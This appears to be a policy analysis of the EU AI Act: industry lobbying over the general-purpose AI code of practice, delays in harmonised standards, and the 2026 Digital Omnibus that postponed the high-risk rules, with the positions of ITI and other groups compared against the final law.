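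Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act thought the drafts were too weak. In March 2025 a group including Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's lead negotiators, wrote to Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen that the drafts were narrowing the Act, according to ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of big tech* (2025). Their main example was that assessing several risks to fundamental rights and democracy had become "entirely voluntary", as Eunews reported. The Act's text supports their objection, because its definition of systemic risk expressly includes harm to fundamental rights. Their complaint is compatible with the complaint that the drafts went beyond the Act on outside testing, because the two concern different parts of the drafts.

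ITI's reaction to the final code of 10 July 2025 was cautious. Andrews reported that Leto Barone, ITI's lead on AI in Brussels, said companies would have to decide whether the code was workable. He called for clear Commission guidelines that left enough time to comply, since the rules for models would begin to apply three weeks later. CCIA Europe's *AI Act* (2025) said that the code "still imposes a disproportionate burden on AI providers". ITI had signed similar criticism of the draft two months earlier, but CCIA's verdict on the final text can't be attributed to ITI. A search found no comment by Lobrano on any version of the code.

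### Lobbying and access to the drafters

Corporate Europe Observatory argues that the technology industry had far too much access to the people writing the rules. It counted 97 meetings on AI between senior Commission officials and outside groups in 2023, of which 84 were with companies and trade associations, 12 with civil society and one with academics. ITI, a trade association, met Jourová's staff that November.

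The imbalance is striking, but meeting counts and spending are both crude measures of influence. A company can hold many meetings and still lose the argument, and industry did lose on whether to regulate models at all. Figures for the whole industry are also weak evidence about ITI, because its declared costs were only slightly more than 0.5% of the digital industry's total for 2023.

In *Coded for Privileged Access* (2025), Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, a German group that campaigns for transparency in lobbying, drew on interviews and lobby papers to report that model providers had dedicated workshops with the experts who chaired the drafting of the code, while most other participants had only large online meetings. Some special access is defensible because providers know things about training and testing that nobody else does, but they also had the most to gain from weaker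 commitments. The complaint concerns companies that build models, which include several ITI members but not ITI itself.

Benifei and four other members of Parliament made a related charge after the final version came out. According to Andrews, they wrote that most providers had reportedly received the full final draft, while the Commission had not consulted the Parliament on significant late changes. They said these changes removed commitments on public transparency and weakened the assessment of risks. If the report about the draft is true, it's better evidence of privileged access than any count of meetings, because it concerns a particular text at the moment when changes mattered most. Benifei also said negotiators had secured important protections for copyright and fundamental rights, so he did not regard the code as a complete victory for industry.

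### Which ITI members signed

A day after the code's publication, Google and Meta had not decided whether to sign and OpenAI was still studying the text, according to Agence Europe's *Following publication of code of practice on AI models, sector’s major players*. Google and OpenAI later signed. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* also lists Amazon, Microsoft, IBM and Anthropic as signatories. Anthropic was still an ITI member when the code came out.

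Meta, which was on ITI's member list in 2022, publicly refused to sign the code. It argued that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. ITI and its co-signatories had made very similar criticisms of the draft. Apple and Nvidia, both ITI members that develop their own models, are not on the Commission's list either. Signing is optional, so their absence does not show that they object to the code.

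The European Commission promises companies that sign the code a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty than those that show compliance in other ways. Signatories also sit on a taskforce, chaired by the Commission's AI Office, that discusses how to apply the code. A large developer could dislike parts of the text and still find these benefits worth signing for.

The warning that an overly burdensome code would deter participation did not come true for most of ITI's large model developers. The final edits may have satisfied them, or the warning may have been partly a negotiating tactic. Either way, the 2025 joint statement was a poor predictor of what individual members would do. Leto Barone said that companies would have to decide for themselves, which was probably the most that ITI could say on behalf of all of them.

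### Enforcement from August 2026

The Commission has been able to fine model providers since 2 August 2026, but enforcement for models on the market before August 2025 starts a year later, according to CEPIS's *European Commission Receives Final General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell are among those who signed an open letter urging the Commission to make full use of its powers over models with systemic risk, according to CERNAI, a research centre at the University of Pavia. A search found no statement by Lobrano or ITI on how the Commission should use these powers. The closest statement it found was Leto Barone's request in July 2025 for sufficient time to comply. The Commission kept to the August 2025 start date, but the Act already gave providers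 of new models a year before they could be fined.

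## When the rules should apply: standards, guidance and the AI omnibus

### What a company loses without a standard

The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems are mostly general. Article 15, for example, requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but gives no figure. Harmonised standards should supply the detail. A company that follows one gets a presumption of conformity, which the European Commission says shifts the burden of proof onto authorities, who must treat the company's system as compliant unless they can show that it isn't. The Joint Research Centre's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* says the presumption begins only once the standard appears in the EU's Official Journal.

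A standard could explain, for example, how to test the recruitment tool that predicts how well each applicant would do the job, and what records to keep. The tool's maker could then follow the instructions and file the results. An authority that doubted the tool would have to prove that it fell short even though its maker had followed the standard.

Without a standard, the firm has to choose its own measure of accuracy, decide what level is good enough and defend both choices in its documentation. It can still sell the tool legally, but it may not learn whether it chose well until an authority investigates, and it may have to redo the work if a later standard takes another approach. A provider of biometric systems, such as face recognition, may check its own compliance if it fully applies harmonised standards. If it can't, it must pay an outside body to do the check.

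### How late the standards and guidelines were

The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, Europe's main standards bodies, to start work in 2023. The standards were due in August 2025, a year before most high-risk rules were to apply, but in April 2025 the two bodies told Euronews (2025) that work would continue into 2026. Smith writes in *Navigating the AI Act standards maze* that the delay did not surprise many of the people involved. Hundreds of experts were arguing about working methods, governance and who could take part, and they had to weigh speed against technical quality.

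Small companies had the most reason to worry, since few of them can pay lawyers to interpret the Act. In a letter to the Commission before the 2026 deadline, the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small technology firms, said that only 15 of 45 standards had been published and that it expected nearly half to be unfinished when the rules began to apply. Standards were still missing in June 2026, when Preiss and Newman (2026) interviewed the head of another European standards body for *ETSI chief eyes larger AI role as EU grapples with standards gap*.

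The Commission also missed the Act's February 2026 deadline for explaining which systems count as high-risk, and published only drafts that May. Some governments had been slow to name the authorities that would enforce the rules.

The Commission had an alternative to delay. The Act lets it write its own "common specifications" when standards are missing, and following these also gives a presumption of conformity. In April 2025 a spokesperson told Euronews that the Commission might consider "temporary alternative solutions", but in November it proposed postponing the rules.

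### ITI's position before the omnibus

A search found no statement by Lobrano, or by ITI alone, on the late standards, a postponement or the omnibus, though ITI may well have published one. In the joint statement on the code of practice that EuroISPA published in spring 2025, ITI and nine other associations asked for timelines that "allow companies sufficient time to comply". They named no date and did not ask lawmakers to amend the Act. Both that statement and Leto Barone's similar request in July concerned general-purpose models, so neither called for postponing the high-risk rules.

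Others were much more direct. In July 2025, 46 senior executives from companies including Airbus, ASML, Mistral and Mercedes-Benz asked for a two-year pause in the rules for both high-risk systems and general-purpose models, according to The Star's *European companies urge EU to delay AI rules* (2025). Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door* reported that the Commission refused a general grace period at that stage.

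Denmark, which then chaired the Council, took up the idea. Its digital minister, Caroline Stage Olsen, argued that companies lacked the standards and guidelines they needed to comply, and asked, "if they can't comply, what's the point?" Agence Europe reported the remark in *Danish Presidency of Council of EU still pushing for regulatory pause*.

### Floating dates or fixed dates

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed to tie the high-risk rules to the availability of standards or other compliance tools. Niestadt (2026), in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for the European Parliament, explains how this would have worked. Once the Commission confirmed that the tools were ready, companies would have had a further six months for Annex III uses and twelve for Annex I products, up to a final deadline:

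- Annex III start = the earlier of (confirmation + 6 months) and 2 December 2027
- Annex I start = the earlier of (confirmation + 12 months) and 2 August 2028

If the Commission had confirmed readiness on 1 March 2027, the rules for recruitment tools would have started on 1 September 2027 and those for medical devices on 1 March 2028. A company could not have known either date until that confirmation.

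The Council and the Parliament preferred fixed dates and chose the Commission's two final deadlines. This gives companies certainty, and they never have to comply sooner than the proposal would have required. Job applicants, however, have to wait for protection from biased recruitment tools until the latest date the proposal allowed.

Industry groups disagreed about whether the rules should apply from fixed dates or depend on when standards were ready. CCIA Europe's *Position Paper on the European Commission’s Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) called for more realistic deadlines, and Niestadt records that the association wanted the same two fixed dates. SME United, which represents small businesses, wanted to keep the link to standards. Two telecoms associations wanted a full year after the standards were in place. A fixed date is easier to plan for, but the rules could then apply before the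 standards are ready.

### The joint statement of 10 April 2026

ITI and fourteen other associations published their requests after the European Parliament and the Council had adopted their positions. The signatories, listed in BSA's *Joint Industry Statement on the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), included technology groups and the carmakers' association ACEA. They called the omnibus "an important step in the right direction" and urged a quick agreement.

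The table compares their requests with the three institutions' positions and the final terms of the deal. The positions are mostly as Niestadt describes them, and the final terms come from *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a summary by the law firm A&O Shearman.

| Request | Commission's proposal | Council | Parliament | Law as adopted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed dates for high-risk rules | Floating dates with final deadlines | 2 December 2027 for Annex III; 2 August 2028 for Annex I | Same as Council | Same as Council |
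| Move all product laws in Annex I Section A to Section B | No | No, but guidance for manufacturers | Yes | Special treatment for machinery; a way to limit duplicate duties for other products |
| 12-month grace period for marking AI-generated content under Article 50(2) | 6 months | 6 months | 3 months | 4 months, to 2 December 2026 |
| Extend the grace period to Article 50(4) | No | No | No | No |
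| Extend the grace period to new systems | No | No | No | No |
| No registration for listed systems that providers judge not high-risk | Yes | No, but simpler registration | No, but simpler registration | No, but simpler registration |
| Make the "nudification" ban consistent with existing guidelines | No ban proposed | Ban | Ban | Ban from 2 December 2026; consistency unclear |

#### Labelling

Article 50(2) requires synthetic content to be marked, and Article 50(4) requires disclosure of deepfakes and of some AI-written text on matters of public interest. The associations argued that companies could not prepare properly while the relevant code of practice and guidance were unfinished.

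They had a point about new systems. Under the final law, the maker of an image generator that went on sale on 1 August 2026 had until 2 December to add the marking. A rival that launched two days later had to comply at once, with the same incomplete guidance. But it's usually easier to build marking into a new product than to add it to an old one, and extending the grace period to every system would have postponed the marking duty for the whole market.

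The associations got none of their three labelling requests. The final law allowed four months, down from the six the Commission had first offered.

#### Product laws

If a product law moves from Section A to Section B, the AI requirements apply to manufacturers mainly through the law for their sector. A company that makes robots, for example, must already comply with EU machinery law, and would prefer one set of tests and documents to two. The signatories said the move would avoid duplication while keeping safety standards high. Among the companies ITI has represented, it would mainly help device makers.

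According to Niestadt, the Standing Committee of European Doctors warned that changes to sectoral laws, such as the one on medical devices, could leave the AI Act's safeguards without effect. The risk depends largely on what each sector's law requires. For example, a rule that a device must not overheat does not ensure that its software works equally well for men and women.

The compromise addresses this fairly directly by giving machinery its own route and, for other products, letting the AI Act's requirements give way only where the sector's law offers equal or better protection. Lawmakers also narrowed the definition of a safety component, so that a feature added purely for convenience does not make a product high-risk unless its failure would endanger someone.

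#### Registration and nudification

The signatories argued that dropping registration for systems that providers judge not high-risk would relieve "companies and enforcement authorities". The claim about enforcement authorities is doubtful, because the EU's data protection authorities, which do enforcement work themselves, opposed the change in a joint opinion. The Parliament and the Council both kept registration but reduced what companies must enter.

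The associations supported a ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent or child sexual abuse material. They asked only that it fit the Commission's guidelines on prohibited practices. Those guidelines predate the ban, so it is hard to say whether the final wording fits them. A provider breaks the new rule if its system is meant to produce such material. It also does so if users can foreseeably and repeatedly produce it without major technical changes and the provider has no adequate safeguards. Companies selling general image generators may therefore be liable for a use they never advertised.

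### Whether to separate the delay from the reform

DIGITALEUROPE agreed that the delay was necessary, but its February paper, *AI omnibus* (2026), argued that the proposal and the debate around it missed the core issue. In a press statement the same day, DIGITALEUROPE (2026) urged lawmakers to ask the Commission to split the postponement from the rest of the proposal, so that it could pass quickly while the reform took more time. It was especially concerned about makers of machinery, medical technology and industrial software, who faced overlapping checks.

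O'Shea (2026) reports in *Industry calls on European Parliament to intervene on AI Act* that almost 50 industry organisations repeated the request in March. They pointed out that the EU had already done this with its sustainability rules. AFME, a trade association for banks in financial markets, took a similar position in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Its top priority was a fixed delay to December 2027, "by separation from the rest of the AI Omnibus if necessary".

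The April signatories instead asked for a swift agreement on the whole package. The two approaches were not completely opposed, and ACEA signed both the April statement and a March letter published by DIGITALEUROPE (2026). A separate delay would almost certainly have passed in time, but lawmakers would then have had less reason to hurry over product law or registration. Keeping the package together pressed them to settle the harder questions but risked missing the August deadline.

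EU lawmakers came close to missing the deadline. Talks collapsed on 28 April over product safety law, and negotiators reached a deal only in the early hours of 7 May, after about nine hours of talks, according to techUK's *EU AI Omnibus Deal Reached* (2026). The European Parliament announced that it had approved the text on 16 June, and the law firm Garrigues reports that the Council adopted it on 29 June.

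Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reported that the Official Journal published the result on 24 July as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. The regulation entered into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, six days before the high-risk rules for Annex III uses were due to start. Those rules now start 16 months later than planned, and the high-risk rules for Annex I products start 12 months later.

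DIGITALEUROPE's fear that the rush would sacrifice deeper reform proved at least partly justified. CCIA Europe (2026), which signed the April statement with ITI, complained that "so much effort and political grandstanding" had produced so few results. Raposo (2026), writing from outside the industry, argued in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the changes were more cosmetic than real and that Brussels had only given itself more time. DIGITALEUROPE (2026) itself congratulated the negotiators and called for further simplification.

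### Why the matches do not prove influence

ITI and its co-signatories got the fixed dates they wanted, but they could hardly have caused this in April, because the Council had adopted the same dates on 13 March and the Parliament's committees had followed on 18 March. The signatories said they "welcome the alignment" between the two, so they were endorsing a decision lawmakers had practically made. CCIA Europe and the banks had already asked for fixed dates in January, and Denmark had pressed for a pause the previous autumn.

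In most rows of the table, a reader can predict the final law from the positions of the Council and the Parliament, without knowing what the associations wanted. The two lawmakers agreed on fixed dates and registration, and their common position became law. They compromised on product law and the length of the grace period, where they had disagreed. Neither had proposed a grace period for Article 50(4) or for new systems, and the associations' requests for these were unsuccessful.

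This is what one would expect if the April statement had no effect. It may have had a small one, for example by encouraging the Parliament to hold out for the machinery compromise, but manufacturers and other business groups were asking for the same thing. Associations may have had more influence earlier, while the Commission was still writing the proposal. Niestadt reports that several business representatives asked the Commission to revise the high-risk timetable when it called for evidence in autumn 2025, but does not name ITI among them.

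### The case against delay

Consumer groups, trade unions and digital rights organisations opposed the postponement. *Digital Omnibus Simplification Must Not Be Tool for Deregulation* (2025), published in October by the European civil liberties network Liberties, argued that calls to "stop the clock" must be "rejected out of hand". After the Commission published its proposals, EDRi's *Commission’s Digital Omnibus is a major rollback of EU digital protections* (2025) warned that they endangered the foundation of human rights in EU technology policy. The European Trade Union Confederation's *Commission must respect EU rule-making rather than bowing to Silicon Valley* (2025) called on the Commission to withdraw the whole package.

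The European consumer organisation BEUC argued in *EU's plan to simplify digital laws to benefit mainly large companies* (2025) that the package would mainly help large technology companies from outside Europe. That may be true of the package's changes to privacy law, which BEUC also criticised. The argument is less convincing for the delay to the high-risk rules, because European manufacturers and small firms wanted a delay too, and the omnibus did not postpone the duties on general-purpose models.

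A better objection is that the delay harms the people the Act should protect. Someone who applies for a job in early 2027 can still rely on privacy and discrimination law, but the maker of the recruitment tool does not yet have to test it under the Act or design it for human oversight. Some of the effect will also outlast the delay, because the Act generally exempts high-risk systems that are already on the market when the rules start, unless their design later changes significantly. A later start therefore exempts more systems, in some cases for years.

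Critics also objected that the Commission did not carry out a separate impact assessment. The Commission argued that its amendments were technical, but postponing the central part of a law by more than a year is hard to describe as technical. The Commission did estimate that the new timetable would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million, but the estimate leaves out any harm to people during the delay.

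Opposition among lawmakers is harder to trace. Governments were split in September 2025, according to Agence Europe's *EU27 remain divided over potential postponement of implementation of AI Act*. MLex's *EU's digital chief backs AI Act timeline, spurs standard setters* reported that Virkkunen, the Commission's digital chief, also opposed a delay that month and wanted the standards and authorities to be ready on time. The Commission proposed a delay two months later. In the Parliament's committees, 101 members voted for the joint report, 9 voted against and 8 abstained. The vote covered the whole report, so some of the nine may have objected to something other than the dates. A search found no public explanation from a member who opposed the postponement.

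Industry replied that rules protect nobody if companies don't know how to follow them and no authority is ready to enforce them. This is fairly persuasive for 2026, and Daniel Schnurr of the Centre on Regulation in Europe, a think tank, also considered the extension reasonable. But company engineers help write the standards that companies are waiting for, so an industry that gains from every postponement also has some control over when the standards are finished. There is no evidence that companies slowed the work on purpose. If the standards are late again in 2027, companies can make the same argument, but the fixed dates that ITI supported will not change unless lawmakers amend the Act a second time.
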